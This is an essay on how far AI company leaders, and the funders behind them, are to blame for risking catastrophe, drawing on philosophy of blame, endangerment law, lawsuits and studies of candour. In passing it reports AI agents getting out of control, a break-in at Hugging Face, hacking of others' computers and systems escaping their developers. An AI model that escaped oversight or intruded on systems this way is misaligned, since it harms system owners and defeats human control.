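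Her better defence is that she sincerely thought the risk was morally acceptable. Rosen argues that a mistaken moral belief can excuse as fully as a mistaken factual one, provided the person wasn't careless in forming it. His example is an ancient slaveholder who lived when nobody suggested that slavery was wrong. Like Zimmerman, he traces all blame back to an act the person believed was wrong. In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Bjornsson describes a case closer to Ruth's, in which Vera knows a vase might be behind a door but thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it. She seems blameworthy because she gives too little weight to the damage, but on Rosen's view she might not be.

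Harman holds that many people who do wrong deserve blame even if they formed their moral beliefs carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one defense of this view, which is that to be blameworthy, people need only be aware of the features that make their act wrong. Ruth knew that her system might kill people, so she met this condition whether or not she thought releasing it was wrong. Mason (2015) takes a middle position, reserving ordinary blame for people who know they are doing wrong but accepting a second kind of blame for those whose moral ignorance shows ill will.

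Harman's view seems more convincing for Ruth. Unlike the slaveholder, who had never heard an argument against slavery, anyone running an AI company today has heard many arguments against taking such risks. Ruth also stands to profit from believing the risk is acceptable. Michele Moody-Adams points out that people who benefit from a practice often avoid seeing what is wrong with it, which makes their ignorance look less innocent. Even if Rosen is right, others could be justified in stopping Ruth, because excusing her would not make the release right.

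Martin's ignorance is factual, like Anne's, but Anne had no reason to check the sugar. Rosen agrees that Martin had a duty to ask questions and stop to think, but would blame him for neglecting it only if he knew at some point that he was doing wrong. Harman replies with the case of a doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart and prescribes a drug to which the patient is fatally allergic. The doctor never believed that it was fine to skip the chart, so no false belief excuses the omission. The same is true of Martin if he never considered whether he ought to investigate. If he suspected a danger and avoided reading about it, he was aware of the risk and may have been reckless.

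Ruth deserves more blame than Martin if she carried on exactly as he did, because she knew what she was risking. But she may deserve less if she used what she knew to test her system thoroughly and delay it when the results were bad.

### Why reckless-endangerment law fits poorly

Some US states make it a crime to endanger people recklessly, even if nobody gets hurt. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20* requires that the conduct create a substantial risk of serious physical injury. Pennsylvania's *Recklessly endangering another person* covers conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury. It seems these laws could apply to a builder who accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe.

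A prosecutor would first have to prove the danger. In *Commonwealth v. Pyatt*, a Pennsylvania court said that one element of the crime is that the conduct "must have placed another in danger", so the builder's belief that there was a risk may not be enough. If Bethe was right that the atmosphere could not ignite, the Trinity test never endangered the planet, whatever Compton feared. An AI company could similarly argue that its system was never capable of causing a catastrophe, and experts would disagree about whether that was true. The company could also point out that its competitors took similar risks, which would make it harder to prove a gross deviation from how law-abiding people behave.

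The penalties don't fit either. Both states class the offence as a misdemeanour, the less serious category of crime, and neither law distinguishes between endangering one person and endangering eight billion.

Prosecutors have found it hard to convict manufacturers even after people have died. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about a flaw in the fuel tank, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver, not the company.

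A California case went the other way. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour. People had warned her about them repeatedly, and in about thirty earlier incidents the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. A jury convicted her of murder, and the state's supreme court later held that the charge required her to have known that she was endangering someone's life, but not to have known that death was highly probable. A builder whose system killed somebody after a long series of similar incidents might be in a comparable position, but no court would be left to try a builder whose first serious accident caused human extinction.

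## Whether openly declaring the aim and the danger reduces or increases culpability

Ruth, the executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, could keep her estimate private or publish it. Several people who run real AI companies have published theirs. Some observers credit them for honesty, while others think that publishing such an estimate and continuing to build AI makes their conduct worse.

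### An aim, a forecast and a pledge

Builders' public statements mix aims, forecasts and conditional pledges, which matter for blame in different ways. "We will build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, is an aim. "It may kill people" is a forecast. A conditional pledge begins "we will stop if".

A declared aim shows what the speaker intends. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a company that announces it will build superintelligence has made the system its conscious object, but not any deaths the system might cause. A forecast shows what the speaker believes about the risk, and awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence. A pledge gives other people grounds for complaint if the speaker breaks it.

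Sam Altman made his best-known forecast in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which opened a 2026 lawsuit, quotes him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". The remark sounds half like a joke, but he also wrote on his blog that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

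Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

The most widely read statements came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that two of his former colleagues then agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.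 Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to supervise very capable systems, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which states their aim by calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their forecast that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and their pledge that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that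 a lab would need safeguards in place before each step up.

The sentence about never building superintelligence states a preference but gives no test result that would make OpenAI stop on its own. OpenAI had earlier made a firmer pledge. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesman said that OpenAI had put the training of its strongest models on hold and would restart it only with more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Outsiders could check that promise more easily, although they would need to know which safeguards he meant.

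Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if "we" build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently. Axios quotes him at greater length, but this sentence is a conditional forecast. It doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, though such a forecast is easy to mistake for a pledge.

The forecasts are also weaker evidence about the builders' own conduct than they seem. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", so his figure is evidence of what he believes, and only indirectly of what Anthropic as a group agent believes. Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, including what rivals and governments do, and it isn't a probability of extinction. To judge Anthropic, we would need to know how much he thinks his own company adds to the danger. His public statement is consistent with believing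 that the risk would be 27% without Anthropic, in which case he thinks the company makes people safer, or that it would be 23%, in which case he thinks the company adds two percentage points to the risk.

### The argument for blaming open builders less

Someone who wants to give open builders credit can argue as follows:

1. A builder who announces the aim and the danger deceives nobody about either.
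2. People who know about a danger can respond to it, for example by refusing to work for the company or by voting for limits.
3. Candour also invites regulation, which reduces the danger.
4. Someone who deceives nobody, lets others respond and helps to bring about limits is less to blame than someone who takes the same risk in secret.
5. So an open builder is less to blame than a secretive one.

The conclusion is plausible partly because secrecy is an unattractive alternative. People resent tobacco and oil companies for hiding what they knew as well as for the harm they did.

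The first premise is true only if what builders say in public matches what they say in private. Coxon doubts that it does. In a passage that Axios quotes, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible to the press, but that he heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, the public has heard a milder forecast than the one the builders believe. A company can also be open about a distant danger while concealing a near one. For example, it might talk freely about extinction but not mention that it ran last week's hacking test without monitors, which is what the owners of nearby computer systems most need to know.

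How far people can respond to a warning depends on whether they hear it and what they can do about it. Altman published his in 2015, yet Axios describes an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. Most of the people concerned seem not to have known about information that had been public for eleven years. Many of them still can't do much. An engineer can resign and a customer can cancel a subscription, but someone in a country with no AI industry has no AI job to leave and no vote over the companies that matter.

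Evidence on the third premise is mixed. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement that day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This response would have been hard to get if each company had kept quiet about the danger. But Public Citizen, a consumer group, accuses the big technology companies of fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then crying for help when the dangers arrive. A company that does this deserves little credit under the third premise, because its lobbyists are working against the response its warnings are supposed to produce.

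### The argument for blaming them more

Other people hear the same statements and become angrier. They can argue:

1. A forecast of catastrophe proves that the builder knew about the risk.
2. A builder who knew about the risk can't offer ignorance as an excuse.
3. Telling people about a risk is no substitute for getting their consent.
4. So an open builder who carries on is knowingly imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it.

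The computer scientist Cal Newport takes roughly this line in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He describes Hubinger and Marks as saying that they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction. "And now they're bragging about it," he complains. Newport doubts that AI agents built on today's language models could become superintelligent. But he can consistently think a forecast is wrong and condemn people who believe it and continue, because belief can be enough for guilt, as with Dorfman the poisoner.

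Newport is less fair about the tone. Hubinger admitted that his company had no plan for its most important problem, which is something people rarely brag about. Newport also writes that the researchers "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither Hubinger's statement nor Marks's includes that.

In a comparison from Axios that explains much of the anger, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Passengers would ask why Boeing was building the aircraft, and few would be reassured by the honesty. But the comparison also gives some support to the view that openness reduces culpability, because travellers who have heard the warning can refuse to board the new planes.

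Strawson's account of blame suggests another reason for anger that the numbered argument leaves out. Telling people that you might kill them and then carrying on can show contempt, because it makes clear that their objections won't change anything. Someone who hides a risk may at least be ashamed of it. Whether an announcement is contemptuous depends on what the speaker does with the replies. A founder who publishes a 10% estimate, listens to critics and postpones the release treats them with respect. Publishing the figure and then releasing the system on schedule without answering anyone is more insulting.

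Even if the whole argument succeeds, it removes only an excuse. A builder who openly declares the aim and the danger can still try to justify the risk by pointing to the benefits of the work.

### Changing the evidence but not the guilt

Both arguments may give too much weight to the announcement itself. Suppose that Rachel runs a company like Ruth's, has the same 10% estimate and releases an identical system. Ruth published her estimate, but Rachel wrote hers in a diary. Both systems do terrible harm, and the police later find the diary. It makes Rachel's recklessness much easier to prove, but she was already reckless before they found it. On this view, openness affects the evidence of guilt without making anyone more or less guilty.

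This seems right about the risk itself. Ruth and Rachel believed the same thing and did the same thing, so it would be strange to blame either more for taking the risk. But Rachel also hid a deadly danger from people who had a right to know about it, so in Zimmerman's terms she is to blame for more things. Ruth avoided that second wrong, but this doesn't make her less to blame for the first, just as telling the truth about a burglary doesn't make a burglar less to blame for it.

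The view holds only if publishing the estimate changes nothing else, and sometimes it changes a lot. A hospital that reads Ruth's warning might keep a backup network ready, in which case she has put its patients in less danger than Rachel has. Or an engineer might send Ruth good evidence that the true risk is 30%. If she still carries on, she does so knowing more than Rachel and is more to blame. Ruth might also have promised to stop after any serious incident, and breaking that promise would be a wrong that Rachel could not commit, because she promised nothing.

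### A drunk driver, a surgeon and a protester

Other people also announce that they are about to do something risky or illegal, and their announcements don't all have the same effect.

If a drunk driver tells the whole street that he is drunk and then hits someone, nobody would think the announcement made him less to blame. It would make him easier to prosecute, but it is hard to see that he did anything worse than an equally drunk driver who knew he was drunk and said nothing. This example fits the view that openness affects only the evidence. The argument for mitigation is stronger if he tells his passengers before they get in, because those who ride with him anyway have less to complain about. But pedestrians have as much to complain about as before, and most of the people at risk from AI are more like the pedestrians.

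Suppose a man says he is drunk, asks someone to take his keys, and drives off when nobody does. An AI lab does something similar when it asks for regulation and keeps building in the meantime. Asking shows some good will, and anyone who could easily have taken the keys did wrong by ignoring him. But he could also have put them down himself. A lab might reply that other labs are already taking the same risk and that it is the most careful of them. This is the replaceability argument, and it needs the same evidence here as anywhere else.

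Declaring a risk does not remove blame by itself. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that one in ten people die during an operation. The patient signs the consent form, the surgeon operates with great care, and the patient dies. The surgeon did nothing wrong, because the patient knew the risk and was free to refuse it, the operation was meant to help that patient, and the surgeon was careful. Reading the same risks to someone strapped to the table would excuse nothing, and even a signed form does not excuse careless surgery.

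A surgeon tells the patient the risks of an operation and then asks for consent. AI builders have published something like the list of risks, but they have given the people exposed to those risks no way to consent. The comparison therefore supports the premise that disclosure is no substitute for consent. Secrecy is still worse, because consent requires disclosure, and a surgeon who hid the risk would take away the patient's chance to choose.

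Civil disobedience offers the best case that openness reduces culpability. In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King Jr. wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". The philosopher John Rawls later made openness part of his definition of civil disobedience. Besides supplying evidence, openness lets a protester at a segregated lunch counter appeal to other citizens' sense of justice, which someone who breaks the same law in secret does not do.

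Builders can claim some of this credit if they publicise a danger in order to get laws passed. But King's protester takes most of the risk personally and accepts the punishment, whereas an AI builder puts most of the risk on other people. Even a builder willing to accept punishment may be unable to pay for the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite an amended filing that Anthropic made in November 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. No company could pay a penalty on that scale.

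### Whether a declaration can create responsibility

People can declare in advance that they will accept the consequences of what they do. If such a declaration works, it creates a responsibility the speaker did not have before. Words do create and remove duties in other cases. A promise gives the speaker a new duty, and a patient's consent gives the surgeon permission to operate.

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) asks whether people can take responsibility for what an AI system does simply by saying that they do. He assumes for the sake of argument that some systems create responsibility gaps. According to Champagne and Tonkens, a military commander can and must accept, ahead of time, liability to blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under the commander's control may do. Kiener rejects this. He argues that people can instead make themselves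 answerable for the harm, either before or after it happens.

Answerability seems easier to take on by choice than blame, because saying "blame me" doesn't change what a person knew, intended or could control. A commander who says it about a malfunction nobody could have foreseen might have to resign or pay compensation, but would still not be guilty of anything. Anyone can promise the victims' families a full explanation, though, and they can then insist on getting one.

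Most of the builders' statements don't commit them to answering for harm. Hubinger told people what he feared, but not who would answer to them if it happened. The founder in the hospital case could go further by saying, "If our agent harms patients, I will explain to their families exactly what we knew." Under strict answerability, the founder probably owes them that explanation already, because the company built the agent. Such a declaration would make more difference where someone's connection to a harm is in doubt. In the Minab case, for example, the company that supplied an AI model for the targeting system could have agreed beforehand to answer for any strike in which the military had used the model, even without proof that the model's output had affected the choice of target.

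A declaration can add to the speaker's duties without cancelling anyone else's. When a chief executive says "I take full responsibility", the engineer who secretly deleted a bad test result is still just as much to blame. An offer to answer for the harm afterwards is of very little use if the harm is human extinction, since nobody would be left to hear the explanation. A pledge to stop in time is much more useful for dangers on that scale.

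### A lawsuit built on the companies' own words

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: developing AI that improves itself, developing AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

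Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote the companies partly to show that they knew of the danger. They write that the companies "have been frank" and cite Altman's remarks from 2015, Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's 2014 comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

The quotations are strong evidence of knowledge. Most come from people who run the companies, and nobody tricked or forced them into speaking. But some are old, and what Altman believed in 2015 is only indirect evidence of what he believes now. Anthropic's warning about insurance is recent, but companies tend to list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits.

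The plaintiffs also use the quotations to show that the danger is real, saying that the companies "are not wrong" and that science and independent experts support their claims. The quotations are weaker evidence of the danger itself. Compton may have feared an atmospheric fire that could never have started, and AI executives may be wrong too. The plaintiffs also say that the companies don't fully understand their own systems, which makes the companies' probabilities sound like guesses. The plaintiffs could fairly answer that people who build powerful systems without understanding them should expect trouble. Their best evidence that AI agents can get out of control comes from actual incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, though the harm from these was very small compared with extinction.

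The plaintiffs are asking for an order to stop, which would enforce a forward-looking duty rather than punish anyone for the past. They may therefore win without showing that any executive deserves blame. If so, what the executives knew would matter less than whether the danger is serious and the practices are illegal.

Meta declined to comment on the complaint and the other companies did not immediately respond, Claims Journal reports. No company had filed a response by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny, and none appears to have answered the complaint publicly since. A company could argue that its chief executive was describing what might happen if everyone handled AI badly, and was not admitting anything about its own products. That would be a reasonable reply to the use of Amodei's 25%, but a less convincing one to Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence,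 because that remark concerns the company's own work.

The companies being sued for pressing ahead also face an earlier lawsuit for allegedly agreeing in public to slow down. Less than two months before, in September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the public exchange of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement. They argue that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and ABC News reports that his essay asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

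### Whether punishing candour rewards silence

There is a serious objection to holding builders' frankness about the danger against them. If frank companies attract lawsuits and outrage while quiet ones escape, company lawyers might well advise silence, more companies will keep quiet, and the public will lose some of its best information about the risks.

People inside the industry have made a similar argument. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government over its blacklisting. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* quotes their prediction that punishing the company would "chill open deliberation in our field". A government blacklist is more frightening than a quotation in a complaint, but either might lead a cautious employee to say less.

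Silence may offer less protection than it seems to, though. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow nonprofits sued Meta along with the others, even though the statements they quoted from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were much milder than Altman's and Musk's. He had acknowledged concerns about misuse and about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence. Reassuring people is also risky. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the state's claim that the company violated a law against deceptive trade practices by misrepresenting ChatGPT.

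Even so, a company's long record of warnings makes it easier for plaintiffs to win, so the company still has some reason to keep quiet. Critics might promise to blame builders only for what they do and to treat what they say only as evidence. That would be fair, but it wouldn't help much, because the company's lawyer is worried about those words being used as evidence.

The law could protect some kinds of candour. American courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to use a company's repairs after an accident as proof that it had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise put off the repairs. Legislators could give similar protection to safety reports that AI companies send to a regulator. The protection should cover only the report, so that a company that reports a danger and carries on regardless is still responsible for carrying on.

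Legislators could also discourage silence by requiring every large AI company to publish its risk estimates and penalising those that conceal them. A frank company would then be at no disadvantage. Anthropic's warning about insurance suggests that such rules can work. Companies that sell shares to the American public can be penalised for omitting important risks, and Anthropic included this one only two months after its researchers' remarks had caused an uproar.

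### How people react to frankness

The objection about silence assumes that people punish frankness. Psychologists have tested something close to this, though with much smaller wrongs than endangering humanity.

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand, proposes that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong falsely signals that they don't do it themselves. The paper reports five studies. In the first, 619 participants read about four possible wrongs, including a runner taking banned drugs and a student cheating in an exam. Condemning the wrong made a character look better, but only when participants had no information about how the character behaved. In the second study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than directly claiming not to do it. In the third, participants thought worse of someone who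 illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who did so and falsely denied it.

The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. This fits the comparison between Ruth and Rachel fairly well. By admitting what they did, the honest hypocrites avoided the added charge of misleading people, but they had still done what they condemned.

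In the fifth study, participants did not forgive hypocrites who confessed to a different, equally serious wrong. If people judge AI companies in the same way, a confession will help only if it concerns the wrong the company is being judged for. A company that left its monitors off would then get little sympathy for admitting that superintelligence might one day be dangerous.

Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, found that people can judge a speaker more harshly for being frank. Across six studies with 3,545 participants, they compared speakers who said "It is never okay to lie" with speakers who said "It is sometimes okay to lie". Both groups then told equivalent lies. Participants judged the speakers who said lying is sometimes okay to be less moral, even though their words matched their behaviour and few people privately believe that lying is never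 acceptable. These speakers also fared worse than speakers who took no position. Participants seem to have treated a firm rule as a sign of future honesty, even from someone who had just broken it.

In the first five studies, the gap in moral ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.5 and ratings that follow a bell curve, about 69% of the more flexible speaker's ratings would fall below the absolute speaker's average. Huppert and colleagues also found that speakers expect flexibility to lower their moral ratings, as do US government officials.

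These results are consistent with Jordan's because the speakers admit different things. An honest hypocrite says that an act is wrong and admits to doing it, while the flexible speaker says that the act is sometimes acceptable. An AI executive who says "nobody should be racing like this, and we are racing" resembles the honest hypocrite. One who says "a 10% risk can be worth taking" resembles the flexible speaker, and might get a worse reception than an executive who swears never to gamble with human lives and then does. If people react this way, they reward the least honest of the three executives. This reaction would explain why executives might avoid giving numbers, but it wouldn't show that those who give them are more culpable.

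Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person making it. In a 2005 paper, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which some participants guessed the value of jars of coins, with advice from others who had seen the jars more closely. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. Advisers paid for high guesses inflated their advice more when they had to disclose that incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than guessers who weren't told about the conflict of interest. One explanation is that advisers who had given fair warning felt free to exaggerate.

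Managers at an AI company could make a similar mistake if, after warning the public that their systems might be catastrophic, they start to feel that the public has accepted the risk. Nobody has shown that this happens. The comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers forced the advisers to disclose, while most of the builders spoke up voluntarily, and people who volunteer a warning may already be more careful. A fair test would compare how a company behaved before and after its leaders spoke, for example how long it tested new models and how many of its agents it monitored.

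## Whether funders share responsibility

Builders who publish alarming forecasts can still raise a great deal of money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Buying a share does not by itself harm anyone, so if funders are to blame for what an AI system does, they are to blame for helping someone else do wrong, which philosophers call complicity.

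### Helping with someone else's wrong

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, had just finished a medical talk in a war-torn country when a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer made her complicit in the rapes. *On Complicity and Compromise*, which she wrote with the philosopher Robert Goodin, starts from this question, according to Hugo Slim's review of the book.

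Lepora and Goodin's 2017 summary of their book defines complicity as a secondary contribution that helps cause, or could help cause, a wrong someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone whose involvement could not have helped cause the wrong, such as a person who pardons it long afterward, is less than complicit.

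In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin hold that contributors are responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or "could and should have known," both that they might be contributing and that the other person's act was wrong. Contributors needn't share the wrongdoer's purpose. Kutz, by contrast, bases his complicity principle on intentional participation.

How much blame a contributor deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes this as:

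blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so the teller's total is zero. A contribution counts for more if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it came late in the chain of events, if the contributor can't undo it, or if the contributor helped plan the wrong.

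Suppose releasing the agent in the hospital case was wrong, with a badness of 100, and that responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1. A fund that had read the founder's 10% estimate and supplied much of the money might score 0.8 × 100 × 0.5, or 40. Somebody who bought a few shares without reading anything might score 0.4 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.04. These numbers are invented. Oddly, the badness of the wrong doesn't affect the formula's second part, so fully sharing the purpose of a petty theft would seem to add as much blame as fully sharing the purpose of a massacre.

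It is also unclear what counts as sharing a reckless builder's purpose. Neither fund wanted patients to die, but the founder didn't want that either. The founder did wrong by releasing the agent without enough testing. A fund shared that purpose if it pressed for an early release, but not if it wanted profits and would happily have waited.

This kind of blame is provisional. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) explains that a complicit person owes a moral response, such as challenging the wrong or justifying their own part in it, and that how well they respond partly determines whether they are to blame overall. Slim's example of justified complicity is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews. If the builder did nothing wrong, a funder has no wrong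 to be complicit in.

### From the founding donor to the pension saver

Suppose, then, that an AI company wrongly releases a dangerous system, and that five very different funders have helped to pay for it.

A **founding donor** gave money when the company had only a dozen researchers. The company might not exist without that gift, and the donor can't take it back. But other people made hundreds of decisions between the gift and the release of the AI system. Someone who gave in 2015 also could have known much less about what the gift would lead to than someone who gave in 2025.

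The **venture fund with a board seat** is much more directly involved in the release, because its director can ask for the test results and vote to delay. A director who votes to release early to beat a rival helps make the decision, which is more than complicity. One who argues for delay and loses the vote has at least responded as Stanbury and colleagues ask. If the director never asks about the tests, the fund can't plead ignorance, because it could and should have known.

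A **cloud company paid in shares** supplies the computers on which the system runs. Few contributions are more central, and the company renews this one every month, so it can stop when it learns of a danger. It might reply that it sells computing much as a utility sells electricity. That argument would be stronger if it were paid in cash, because a supplier that holds shares gains if the risky project succeeds. However, the company may have no formal say in the project. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. A large supplier's influence probably comes mostly from its contract.

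A public shareholder's responsibility depends partly on who sold them the shares. Someone who buys new shares gives the company money, but someone who buys existing shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. That second buyer may still help the company a little by keeping up the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise more money or pay its staff in shares.

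The **pension saver** may not know that any of this is happening. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that index funds and 401(k) plans, the workplace pension accounts common in the United States, could soon give ordinary Americans a stake in Anthropic. An index fund buys every company on a list, so the saver never chose Anthropic. The saver's contribution is tiny, barely voluntary and mostly unknowing, so it would be silly to blame anyone much for it. The fund's managers bear more responsibility, because they know what the fund owns and usually vote its shares.

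### Bankers in court

Karl Rasche was one of the most senior executives of Dresdner Bank, which lent very large sums to SS businesses that used concentration camp prisoners as labour. An American tribunal tried him at Nuremberg in the Ministries case. In their *Judgment* of April 1949, the judges found it "inconceivable" that he hadn't known what the loans were for, but they acquitted him on the charge concerning the loans.

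The judges compared a bank to a merchant who sells building materials knowing that the house will be used unlawfully. Such a sale might deserve moral condemnation, they wrote, but they knew of no rule of international law that made it a crime. Rasche had also supported the bank's large annual donations to a fund at Himmler's personal disposal. For these donations, however, nothing showed that he knew of any unlawful use of the money. The tribunal sentenced him to seven years in prison on other charges.

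The same judges convicted another banker, Emil Puhl, the vice president of Germany's central bank. His bank took in gold, currency and jewellery that the SS had stolen from concentration camp prisoners, including gold from their teeth, and credited the proceeds to an account under a false name. Puhl hadn't proposed the arrangement and probably found it repugnant, but he knew the goods were loot and gave orders to handle them secretly. Both bankers knew about the wrongdoing, but Puhl's bank disposed of the stolen property itself, while Rasche's supplied money that others used to do wrong.

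The tribunal's reasoning protects AI investors less than it protected Rasche. The judges stressed that a bank "does not become a partner" in the business it lends to, and earns only interest. A shareholder owns part of the business and profits more when it does better.

More recently, in October 2025, a New York jury made the French bank BNP Paribas pay $20.75 million in total for harm done by a government it had served, Omar al-Bashir's regime in Sudan. The three plaintiffs, refugees from Sudan who are now American citizens, testified that soldiers and militiamen had tortured them, burned them with cigarettes and slashed them with a knife, according to ICTJ's *U.S. Jury Finds French Bank BNP Paribas Complicit in Sudan Atrocities* (2025).

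No banker was present at the torture. BNP's Geneva office had given Sudan's government access to billions of US dollars, in violation of American sanctions. Hausfeld's *Historic human rights verdict*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the jury agreed that these services were a "natural and adequate cause" of the harm. This test, from Swiss law, is roughly whether conduct of that kind ordinarily tends to produce harm of that kind. On the question of what the bank knew, its lawyer argued that it had thought things were improving in Sudan because the UN and the International Monetary Fund were there (Inner City Press, 2025). The jury evidently didn't find this a good enough answer.

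The verdict may not last. The trial judge refused to set it aside in January 2026, but BNP appealed. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Asks Appeals Court to Toss Sudan Abuse Verdict* (2026) notes that it came from the first trial among thousands of refugees' claims. The verdict was also civil, so it doesn't contradict Rasche's acquittal on a criminal charge. BNP had admitted breaking sanctions meant to keep money from Sudan's government. No comparable law forbids funding an AI company, and a lawful investment would be harder to challenge in court even if the investor knew as much as BNP did.

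### Selling the shares

A funder who regrets an investment can sell it. In the 1980s, students and churches pressed universities and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, and a later campaign has asked for the same with coal, oil and gas companies. Campaigners say that owning such shares means profiting from a wrong, and that selling them puts pressure on the company to stop.

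The trouble with the second claim is that when an investor sells shares, the company keeps all its money and the shares pass to someone who probably cares less. If enough people refused to own the shares, the price would fall and the company would find it more expensive to raise money, but the effect seems to be small. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found in 1999 that the South African boycott had little visible effect on share prices. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have since calculated that divestment by socially conscious investors changes a company's cost of capital too little to affect what it builds.

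Supporters can reasonably reply that the publicity matters more than the sale. According to a 2013 Oxford University study of the fossil fuel divestment campaign, the direct financial effect would probably be minor, and the stigma would do more damage by making politicians readier to pass restrictive laws. This is plausible but hard to measure, and it applies only to sellers whom people notice, such as a university that announces its reasons, and not to a pension saver who quietly switches funds.

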